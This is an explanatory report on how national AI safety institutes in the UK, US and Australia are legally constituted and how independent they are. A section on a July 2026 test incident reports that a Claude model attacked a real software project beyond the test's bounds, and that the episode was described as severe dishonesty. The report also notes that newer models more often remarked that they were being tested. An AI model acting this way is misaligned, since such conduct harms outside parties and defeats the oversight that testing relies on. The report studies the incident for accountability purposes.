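# The legal forms of national AI safety institutes and what they mean for independence

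## What an AI safety institute is and what legal forms it can take

An AI safety institute is a body that a government creates or designates to test advanced AI models and advise on their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members of the international network of such bodies as of July 2026: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. A body's official name does not reliably show whether it belongs to this group. The UK institute has been called the AI Security Institute since February 2025, the US center took its third name in autumn 2026, and the EU's equivalent is an office of the European Commission that also enforces the law.

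AI safety institutes differ in legal form as well as in name. Some are part of a ministry, others belong to a standards agency or a university, and a few consist of several organizations acting under one name. Legal form affects an institute's independence, meaning its ability to choose what to test, reach its own findings and publish them without approval from a government or a company.

### What the institutes do

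*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), a study for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is the fullest early account. It compares the British, American and Japanese institutes and finds that all three were technical government bodies with a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Their work centred on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. In 2024 the UK institute was testing whether models could help someone mount a cyberattack, whether they had expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology that could be used for harm, whether they could carry out sequences of actions in ways that people would struggle to control, and whether users could get round their safeguards. Testing before release matters most, because the developer can still add protections.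 Anthropic gave the UK institute its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model to test before release in 2024, and its US counterpart also saw the evaluation.

Araujo and colleagues group three other functions around testing. The first is research, for example on "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. The second is help with standards. The US center drafted guidelines on managing the misuse of powerful models, and the UK institute released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. The third is international cooperation. In October 2026, the British and Canadian governments agreed to share information on the risks of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and to explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026).

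The institutes' mix of work differed from the start. As of late 2024, only the UK institute had published substantial evaluations. The US center had detailed plans, and Japan's institute had announced that it would draw on other countries' tests and do no research and development of its own.

According to CEPA's 2026 commentary *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, a government does this work itself so that it does not have to depend on the companies' own claims or on classified American assessments. Araujo and colleagues argue that government status also helps an institute get access to models, since a company that refuses a polite request may face a stricter rule later. They saw advantages in leaving regulation to others, because an institute without hard powers could stay small, avoid heavy procedure and keep out of political fights. But such an institute needs the goodwill of the companies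 it examines, which raises worries about regulatory capture.

### How the form spread after Bletchley Park

The model for national AI safety institutes came from the UK. In April 2023 the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce. It renamed this the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, the month it hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Until then, companies had normally briefed officials on the risks of their newest models. At Bletchley the participating companies committed to independent testing, according to Mohanty and Bharadwaj's *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), an essay for the research center Carnegie India. The US also announced an institute in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. By October 2024 Singapore, Canada, France and the EU had equivalents or plans for them, and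 people had begun to call this spread the "Bletchley effect".

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to form a network. The 2026 list of members includes Kenya, which did not sign, but not Germany or Italy, which did. The network has since dropped "safety institutes" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

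Some governments built a new organization, as the UK did, and others gave the job to one they already had. CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 think-tank comparison, suggests that new bodies moved faster. Within 81 days of its founding, the UK institute had published a progress report and hired researchers with a combined 50 years of experience at leading AI companies, while the EU's AI Office still had no head for its safety unit after 104 days. These examples are weak evidence for a general rule, because the AI Office had a whole regulation to enforce, and Singapore, which also reused an existing center, had already red-teamed a frontier model, deliberately searching for ways to make it misbehave.

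### Five legal forms, from nearest to ministers to farthest

The legal form closest to ministers is a unit of a ministry, which the British government chose for its institute. The Cabinet Office's *Public Bodies Handbook*, the government's guide to its own types of organization, calls this type of unit an "office or taskforce". A minister can set one up at will, without legislation. Civil servants staff it, its funding is a line in the department's budget, and it usually lasts less than three years.

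An institute can also be a unit of a government agency, like the US center within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is part of the Department of Commerce. The head of the agency then stands between the institute and the minister. How much independence this adds depends on the agency. A British "executive agency", for example, has its own management but legally remains part of its department, according to *Public bodies*, the UK government's current guidance.

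An institute can also operate within a host body farther from government, as Singapore's does at Nanyang Technological University. The host employs the staff and signs the contracts, so the institute can have the practical benefits of a legal identity without having one. The institute also takes on the host's rules and priorities.

A consortium divides the work among several organizations. France's AI Evaluation Center of 2024, for example, brought together Inria, a national computer science institute, and LNE, a national measurement and testing laboratory. A consortium is as independent of ministers as its members are, and it may or may not have its own legal entity.

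The legal form farthest from the executive is a separate body created by statute. No AI safety institute appears to have this form, but the UK's National Audit Office is an example from another field. It scrutinizes government on behalf of Parliament and is not part of the executive.

The British categories show what can change as a body's distance from its ministry grows. The table draws on the *Public Bodies Handbook* and its companion guide, the Cabinet Office's *The Approvals Process for the Creation of New Arm's-Length Bodies*. An arm's-length body is one that a ministry oversees without running day to day, though the label also covers executive agencies.

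| British category | Separate legal personality | Who makes the senior appointments | Source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office or taskforce | No | Minister or department official | Department's budget |
| Executive agency | No | Minister, through a civil service process for the chief executive | Department's budget |
| Non-departmental public body | Usually | Ministers normally appoint the chair and outside board members | Grant from the department, sometimes levies |
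| Non-ministerial department | Usually | Sponsoring minister, usually with scrutiny by Parliament | Usually its own budget, voted by Parliament |
| Parliamentary body | Usually | Usually Parliament | Usually its own budget, voted by Parliament |

Setting up an arm's-length body takes time and effort, so a minister who wants to move quickly has an obvious reason to prefer a taskforce. The Cabinet Office treats a new arm's-length body as a last resort and requires approval from its own ministers and the Treasury. The proposal must also pass at least one of three tests: the function is technical and needs outside expertise, it demands absolute political impartiality, or it must be performed independently of ministers "to establish facts and/or figures with integrity". An institute that measures the dangers of AI models could reasonably claim to pass the first and third tests.

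Categories can also mislead. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, says the official definition may be arbitrary, because some bodies move in or out of it without any significant change in their governance or function.

### Personality, statute, power and independence

People often conflate four properties of these bodies, though a body can have any one without the others. Legal personality is the capacity to own property, sign contracts and be sued in one's own name. A statutory basis is an act of the legislature that creates a body or sets out its duties, so that ministers alone cannot abolish it. Regulatory power is authority over companies, such as a right to demand a model or impose a fine. Independence is the freedom over tests, findings and publication described above.

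Suppose a country sets up four bodies to test AI models, each with only one of four features: legal personality, a statutory basis, regulatory power or independence. The Testing Company has legal personality. The technology minister registered it under ordinary company law, so it owns its computers and can go to court, but no act mentions it, it cannot make a developer hand over anything, and the minister picks its tests and clears its reports. The Testing Unit has a statutory basis, because an act of parliament obliges the ministry to maintain it. It is part of the ministry, has no power over companies, and publishes what the minister approves. The Inspection Desk, also inside the ministry, has regulatory power. It demands models from developers using a power that a general product-safety law gives to the minister, who has delegated it to the Desk. No law mentions the Desk, and the minister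 directs every inspection. The Science Panel, a few professors, has independence, because the minister has promised in writing not to interfere. They choose what to test and when to publish, but they have no act behind them, no legal identity and no power over anyone, and a new minister could withdraw the promise.

Some existing bodies come close to these forms. Britain's prison monitoring boards have a legal basis in a 1952 act but no separate legal personality. Its expert committees usually have neither a statute nor a legal personality, yet the Cabinet Office insists that their advice is politically independent and tells departments that want to control their advisers to use a different kind of body. The EU's AI Office has legal powers over companies but is part of the European Commission.

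Official British guidance is inconsistent about whether a public body's form should depend on how much independence it needs. The *Public Bodies Handbook* says that the freedom a body needs from ministers should determine its category. The companion guide quotes Treasury advice that the need for independence does not determine the form: "Independence is achieved by specifying how the ALB [arm's-length body] is to operate." The Treasury's view fits better with academic work on regulators. *The independence of regulatory authorities*, by Gilardi and Maggetti, distinguishes formal independence, which the law provides, from de facto independence, which is how an agency behaves in practice. Statutes influence de facto independence but don't fully determine it.

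### Six questions to ask of any institute

Legal form leaves so much open that judging how independent an institute is depends on the details. Six questions cover most of them. The three about the director, the budget and the choice of tests are adapted from the signs that Britain's Office for National Statistics looks for when it decides whether government controls an organization: a right to appoint its leaders, funding with conditions attached, and a right to run it from day to day. The other three come from the work of testing other people's AI models.

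1. Who appoints and dismisses the director? Dismissal is the sharper half of the question, because a director whom a minister can remove at any time has a reason to avoid unwelcome findings. Datla and Revesz, in *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)*, include protection from removal in their list of features that might make a US agency independent. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, used appointments of chief executives as their stand-in for the actual independence of West European regulators.

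2. Who sets the budget, and for how long? In 2024 the UK institute had about £100 million, with funding secured until 2030. The US center had $10 million for a single year, and CFG judged it more exposed to short-term politics because Congress decides the sum annually.

3. Who decides what the institute tests? A government can leave each experiment to the scientists and still set the limits of the whole program. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, want the UK institute to help build up a domestic industry of AI testing firms, and they acknowledge that this would take a political decision to widen its mandate.

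4. Who approves publication? A minister's office is one possible gatekeeper. A developer can be another, if the institute accepted confidentiality terms in exchange for seeing the model. An institute may be entirely free to reach a finding that it is not free to release.

5. Who can abolish or move the institute? What a minister set up at discretion, a minister can generally close or hand to another department. A body with its own act lasts until the legislature changes the act, although a government can still starve it of money. A new name or a new parent ministry can redirect an institute's work without anyone closing it.

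6. What entitles it to see a model? The answer may be a law, a contract or simply a company's consent. The EU's AI Office can use legal powers under the EU's AI Act. The UK institute cannot compel anyone and relies on voluntary access. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from it until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that 17 days passed before access resumed. That same month the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI, as Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). A duty to submit to tests would put access on a firmer footing, but the law imposing it would still have to say which body does the testing and who may read the results.

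## United Kingdom: a unit inside a government department

The UK's AI Security Institute has no legal existence apart from the government. It is a directorate, which is a large division of a government department. Since July 2026 it has been part of the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. No act of Parliament created it or sets out its duties. In October 2026 its website still listed it as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which the prime minister had abolished in July.

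### Founded, renamed and moved by announcement

Rishi Sunak's government gave the institute's forerunner, the Foundation Model Taskforce, an initial £100 million. Ministers chose an outsider, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, to chair it, and he stayed on when the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The founding document was DSIT's booklet *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which opened with a message from the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan. The booklet does not bind later ministers as an act of Parliament would.

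In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that he was renaming the body the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) explained the change ten days later in a letter to the chair of the Commons science and technology committee. The institute would leave bias and freedom of speech to other parts of DSIT and concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He had launched a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office and had "instructed the Institute to take a leading role in testing AI models" from any country, open or closed.

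Accounts differ on how much this changed. In the UK government's press release on the renaming, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said that the institute's work would stay the same, and Hogarth said that it had focused on security from the start. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes a broader mandate, though the exclusion of bias points to a narrower one. Kyle needed nobody's consent to change the remit, because no statute defined it.

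The largest change came in July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT. According to the UK government's 22 July fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, science and innovation went to an enlarged business department and digital policy to the culture department. The Cabinet Office received AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the UK institute. Burnham also set up an AI Taskforce in his office to run the government's overall strategy and pursue AI's benefits for growth.

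A British prime minister can divide work among departments without an act of Parliament. If an act gives a power to a particular minister, the government may need a formal order to transfer it, but the institute had no statutory powers.

In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the Institute for Government, Dunlop called the break-up a mistake. She argued that such reorganizations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, including lost productivity, and that DSIT had only just recovered from the disruption of being set up. She also pointed out that the new AI minister's responsibilities were split between two departments. She was writing about government as a whole, but the institute faced the same risk. If it had had its own act of Parliament, it would have kept its structure and duties through the break-up, even if it then answered to a different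 minister.

### What belonging to a department involves

The UK institute reached its third anniversary in November 2026, which few offices or taskforces do, so a permanent team now works under arrangements suited to a temporary one.

The institute's staff are civil servants, who owe impartial service to the government of the day and come under civil service rules on recruitment and pay. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with bringing top technical people into government even though private companies pay more. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar view in their report on AI safety, *Guardrails for growth* (2026). They wrote that access to talent and the voluntary cooperation of companies had made the institute's work possible.

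Because the institute lacks legal personality, the government has to sign its contracts. When the institute announces a partnership with a company, such as its research memorandum with Google DeepMind, the company's legal counterpart is the British state, which may also be one of the company's customers.

Parliament approves a total budget for the Cabinet Office each year, which includes the institute's funding, and the permanent secretary, the department's most senior official, answers to MPs for the spending. As a directorate, the institute has no duty to publish its own annual report and accounts, as an arm's-length body normally would, so outsiders learn its budget and staff numbers mainly when the government chooses to release them.

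Ministers also answer for the institute in Parliament, where MPs put their questions to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Officials can appear before committees, but under long-standing government guidance, the Osmotherly rules, they speak on behalf of their ministers. For example, the witness list for the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), a hearing on 13 October, shows the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, on a panel with Cat Little, the permanent secretary at the Cabinet Office, and a senior official from the business department.

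The Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers government departments, so anyone can ask the Cabinet Office for the institute's papers. Several grounds for refusal closely fit the institute's work, including commercial interests, information that a company gave in confidence, and policy that ministers are still forming. Another covers anything that comes from or relates to the intelligence agencies, including GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ and works with the institute. Officials can use this exemption without weighing the public interest. A separate body would not necessarily be more open. The 2022 act that created ARIA, a research funding agency, left it outside the freedom of information law.

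### The six questions applied to the UK institute

1. Who appoints and dismisses the director? Ministers and senior officials do. The directors in late 2026 were de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. As civil servants they would have ordinary employment rights, but no statute gives them a fixed term or stops the government from moving them to another post.

2. Who sets the budget, and for how long? The Treasury and the Cabinet Office do, subject to Parliament's annual vote. In October 2026 the Treasury announced an additional £120 million for the institute in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The line on the institute gives no number of years, no resulting total and no headcount. A later spending review could also revise the government's earlier commitment to fund the institute until 2030.

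3. Who decides what the institute tests? Its scientists design the experiments, and ministers set the subjects. Kyle's instruction of 2025 is the clearest case. Burnham added more work on 30 November 2026, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He offered the institute's expertise to other countries and committed it to publishing details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

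4. Who approves publication? The institute regularly publishes research under its own name, but on at least one important document the decision was the prime minister's. On 29 November 2026 de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, warned him that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to control it. Burnham told MPs the next day that he would make the letter public, and his office published it that afternoon. The directors had written, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) relates, that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that nobody had reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems. That was alarming, but it also supported the international agreement Burnham was proposing the same day. A finding that embarrassed him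 would have been a better test of the institute's freedom.

5. Who can abolish or move the institute? The prime minister can, as the events of July 2026 demonstrated.

6. What entitles it to see a model? Only the developer's consent. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the government's assessment of a model differs from the company's.

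### The statutory body that ministers promised

Labour won the 2024 election with a manifesto promise of "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), recounts that the government made a similar commitment in that year's King's Speech, which set out its plans for legislation. In November 2024 Kyle went further, saying he would put the companies' voluntary testing commitments into law and turn the institute into an arm's-length body.

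The government then repeated part of this in a formal reply to a parliamentary committee. SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, summarises the reply in *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. Ministers agreed that AI needed its own legislation, said they would soon consult on binding rules for the most powerful models, and promised to place the institute "on a statutory footing".

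A statutory footing would not in itself have made the institute an arm's-length body, with its own management and probably its own board, and such a body can exist without an act of Parliament. Neither change would have given the institute power over companies. According to SCL's summary, the statutory footing was meant to strengthen the institute's voluntary collaboration with developers. ControlAI, a campaign group, cites the government's promise in support of an independent regulator that could enforce safety standards on frontier models, which is much more than ministers had promised.

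By December 2026 the government had done none of this. Rough found in October that ministers had introduced no legislation on the developers of the most powerful models. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but they had not yet used that power. The institute was still a directorate, and the July reorganization had moved it closer to the prime minister.

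Pressure for a law grew during the autumn. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) described patchy laws and many regulators, with no single body coordinating them. That month the AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In November Byrne's committee listed ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework, including no statutory access to models, no independent checks on companies' safety claims and no power to halt a release.

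Burnham accepted some of this in principle. In the transcript published in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the prime minister says that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risk, and might work inside the companies. He presented this as the start of an international conversation and did not announce a bill.

A week later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, ruled out a purely British law. He rejected mandatory independent testing in a BBC interview on 6 December, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He argued that companies in the United States and China develop most frontier models, so Britain could lose access to them if it imposed rules alone. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, places the interview at the end of a week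 of warnings about AI from Burnham and from MI6, the foreign intelligence service. The two ministers' positions are compatible if Burnham wants independent checks only under an international agreement. The institute would then depend on goodwill until other countries agree.

Reynolds's argument has some force, because a developer could release a model elsewhere and keep it out of Britain. But the voluntary system had failed to protect access that September, when the White House asked American companies to hold back their models. Reynolds was also answering a narrower question than Kyle had raised in 2024. A law that only made the institute permanent and gave it a right to publish would impose no obligations on foreign companies, so the risk of losing access is a weak argument against it.

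If Parliament legislates, it will have to decide who holds the new powers. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, a think-tank paper, reports a debate about whether to create a frontier AI regulator soon or wait for a separate bill, perhaps giving ministers interim powers in the meantime. Interim powers would be quicker to set up, but they could leave the institute advising a minister who decides whether to act on its findings.

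### The case for closeness to ministers, and against it

Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. An earlier interim director had come from GCHQ. These appointments gave the institute's scientists direct access to decision-makers and links to agencies that have information companies and universities do not.

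Kyle's 2025 letter lists some of the practical benefits. The institute works with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research organization, on AI's scientific abilities that have both civilian and military uses, and draws on the NCSC's cybersecurity knowledge. Much of this work presumably involves secret information, which is easier to share with civil servants than with an outside body. Narayan has made a broader case. In remarks published by Computer Weekly, he said the government was building scientific capability internally to understand AI systems "as they evolve, not after the fact".

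The letter of November 2026 is the best evidence that being inside government gives the institute influence. Within a day of receiving it, Burnham read parts of it to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, and announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. He told the MPs that the institute had partly prompted his intervention. An arm's-length body could have sent the same letter, but it might have waited longer for a response.

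Closeness also mixes the job of finding risks with the job of promoting AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits Leung with supporting work on economic growth as well as national security. In it, Narayan thanks her for building the institute and for establishing AI Growth Zones, areas the government has chosen for AI infrastructure. This is not improper, since ministers want both things and an adviser has to help with both. But an institute's technology chief may find it harder to publish bad news about a technology she is also helping the prime minister promote.

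Leung's double role is now less demanding, as the institute's vice-chair and as security adviser to Burnham's AI Taskforce. She also has a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The notice named no new technology chief but said Burnham would appoint another AI adviser in due course.

Commercial ties raise a related problem. The 2025 press release announcing the institute's new name also announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore how its Claude models could help government agencies. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, responded that safety evaluation "must be insulated from industry partnerships". She feared that superficial checks in the name of security would clear systems for defence work before they were ready. The ties have since grown. The Treasury package that gave the institute an extra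 £120 million in October 2026 also included a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose models the institute tests.

People also move between government and the companies. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, wrote to Narayan about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister who was taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA. She called this a clear conflict of interest (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). ARIA, unlike the institute, has a statutory basis, so that is evidently not enough to prevent such conflicts.

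The institute's critics have identified motives and opportunities for interference, but none of this is evidence that a minister or a company has changed one of its findings. Those who defend its closeness to government have stronger evidence for their claim that ministers listen to it. The two sides are partly talking about different things, because the defenders are concerned with influence and the critics with independence. The institute's present form gives it much more influence than independence.

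### Who reviews the institute's own tests

In July 2026, during one of the institute's own cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model took harmful actions against a real software project outside the test. OpenAI and Anthropic also reported incidents of their own that summer.

Narayan (2026) gave Parliament the government's account in *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement of 7 September. He said the institute had stopped all relevant activity, investigated and published the results, and was now restricting internet access during tests, monitoring them in real time and isolating models more securely, with advice from the NCSC. He stressed that the summer's incidents had all happened in test or development environments, and that in the institute's case internet access was part of the design. He also acknowledged that existing best practice, together with comprehensive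 monitoring, would almost certainly have prevented the incidents, which is a serious admission about a body whose expertise is the safe testing of AI.

Two longer accounts followed in October. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* concentrates on the model. Its researchers reported that no harm had resulted and replayed the scenario to find out why the model had behaved as it did. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make an attack less likely, although the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

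Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* gives more weight to the institute's choices about the test, which ran with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The company still called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The institute's account differs more in emphasis than in substance, focusing on behaviour that persisted when the researchers changed what the model knew.

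Everyone who wrote these accounts had a stake in the matter. The institute had designed the test, Anthropic had built the model, and Narayan is the minister responsible for the institute. The institute investigated itself, whereas METR, an independent evaluator, examined OpenAI's July incident and published its findings in August 2026.

Several bodies could have done more, but none has a standing duty to investigate when a government AI test goes wrong. The business committee questioned de Zoete in October, but a hearing is not a technical investigation. The NCSC has the skills for one, but it is also the institute's partner. The National Audit Office can examine how departments spend money and run programs.

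One way to fill the gap would be to adopt a rule like the one for British air accident investigations. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch is a unit of the Department for Transport, much as the institute is a unit of the Cabinet Office, but the law guarantees the branch's independence when it investigates. The government could adopt a similar rule for AI incidents without moving the institute out of its department, but the investigators would have to be separate from the institute if they were to examine its own tests.

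### Australia's institute

Australia has chosen a similar form, announcing an AI Safety Institute in November 2025 and placing it in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. ITPro's *Reports*, a news article on possible British regulation, describes the Australian institute as a copy of Britain's voluntary model. The legal risks are also similar, because an Australian prime minister can redistribute work among departments through an Administrative Arrangements Order, which the governor-general signs on the government's advice and which needs no act of parliament. Australia's institute sits in an industry ministry, so its reports go first to a minister whose main job is to help industry grow. Britain's institute was in effect in the same position while DSIT was responsible for both AI safety and the growth of the technology sector, but since July 2026 it has answered to a department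 with wider interests, including national security.

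## United States: a center inside the national standards agency

The US center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency of the Department of Commerce that develops measurements and technical standards. This formally puts it one step farther from ministers than the British and Australian institutes, but White House officials took more and more control of it during 2026.

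The center has had three names. The Commerce Department founded it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining about "censorship and regulations" (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). It took its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in autumn 2026, after President Trump ordered the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, 2026).

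### From the center's director to the president

The center's director answers to the director of NIST, who is also an under secretary of commerce. The NIST director answers to the commerce secretary, who answers to the president. The Senate confirms the secretary and the NIST director, but not the center's director. The president can dismiss all three.

This gives the center a layer of protection that the UK institute lacks, because the head of a scientific agency has that agency's reputation to defend. But the protection depends on who heads the agency, because no law forbids the secretary from giving the center instructions directly or inviting someone from the White House to do so.

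The center has no statute of its own. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) traces it to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Trump revoked that order on the day he returned to office in January 2025, but the center continued because its work rests on laws that apply to NIST as a whole. NIST's 1901 founding act allows it to develop measurements and standards. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 directs it to support technical standards for trustworthy AI and to produce a framework for managing AI's risks. A third law allows federal laboratories to sign research agreements with companies.

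Congress has therefore required NIST to work on AI, but not to keep a center for it. The secretary could give the same work to another part of NIST. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, points out that the law does not set out the center's current duties. These include managing voluntary testing agreements with developers, evaluating foreign models and, in theory, coordinating federal agencies on AI risks. Members of Congress have drafted bills that would write some of these duties into law.

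The center could have lost most of its staff in early 2025. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left that February after a year in the post (Insurance Journal, 2025). Later that month, the administration threatened to lay off NIST employees who were still on probation, which usually lasts a year. Fortune (2025) warned that this might end the center, since most of its staff were recent hires. The center survived and kept testing models, although observers had expected it to shift from safety to speeding up AI, according to Axios.

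### Why a measurement agency

NIST tests technology but does not regulate it. For years it has run public comparisons of face recognition software, and companies submit their algorithms because NIST sells no rival product and cannot fine them. A tester with that reputation might get access to AI models that a developer would hesitate to show a regulator, and both political parties might believe its results.

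Chris Fall, who directed the center from April to July 2026, made the scientific case for it in May, saying that "independent, rigorous measurement science is essential to understanding frontier AI." Ted Budd, a Republican senator, made a more practical argument in a letter of 26 June, writing that NIST's experts had become a trusted resource for leading American developers by working with them (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

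NIST has failed to stay neutral before under pressure from a stronger agency. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the National Security Agency (NSA) had weakened a random number generator that NIST had made a standard for encryption. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014. This matters for AI because the NSA has more secret knowledge and political influence than NIST, and since June 2026 it has led the assessment of AI models' cyber capabilities.

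The center also began with a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities, civil society groups and other organizations, which the Commerce Department announced in February 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta joined, but Elon Musk's companies xAI and Tesla did not, according to Fortune. Members signed research agreements with NIST and contributed expertise to working groups on subjects such as red-teaming and the labelling of AI-generated content.

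Members of the consortium could comment on draft guidance and suggest methods, but they could not choose the center's tests, approve its findings or appoint its director. NIST also controlled the terms of membership. Wired reported in March 2025 that NIST had sent members a revised agreement, removing AI safety and AI fairness from the list of skills it wanted from them and asking them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". A consortium like this can bring in knowledge and lets industry express its views, but it offers little protection against a change of political direction.

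Agreements with single companies work similarly. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes one with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. The center and Scale produced DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. It measures "uplift", or how much a model helps people beyond what they already know. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which usually answered even the questions they had identified as potentially dangerous. Scale's head of policy said the government chose chemistry as the subject. The company published the benchmark in October 2026.

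### A director removed and a rival process created

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the center, but he lasted only four days. The department told Mitchell only that, while Burns was still joining, it had decided to move in a different direction. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, cites a Washington Post report that officials removed him after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon, having refused its request for unrestricted use of the company's technology.

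These accounts are compatible, since the department gave no reason. One reasonable objection to Burns was that the center tests his former employer's models, but officials did not raise it publicly, and he could have recused himself from those tests. The department replaced him with Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

That same month, according to an October report by The Information, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the center: Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. If the report is right, the formal chain of command had stopped matching how the center was run long before the public heard of any change.

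On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency) 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how capable AI models are at cyber operations. The three departments also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

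The order does not mention the center. The three departments had to consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST, and several White House officials. The director of the NSA decides which models are "covered frontier models", meaning those the framework applies to. The order lists the people he should consult, and none of them are from Commerce or NIST.

One argument for this arrangement is that the NSA knows more than NIST about attacks on computer networks, and the order treats AI partly as a new means of attack, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. Budd acknowledged the NSA's expertise in his letter while asking that the two agencies work together. But the classified process covers only cyber capabilities, and the order set up nothing comparable for biology, chemistry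 or loss of control. It also left NIST's existing powers in place, so the center could legally have continued testing and publishing as before.

A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that it had been told otherwise. According to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, administration officials, including Cairncross, had directed the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order. They worried that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The center would continue to test models and share results inside government. Some officials complained to the newspaper that the order gave a new group work that the center already did.

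### The export controls on Anthropic's models

On 12 June Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its two most powerful models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), called this use of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic could not reliably separate American users from foreign ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

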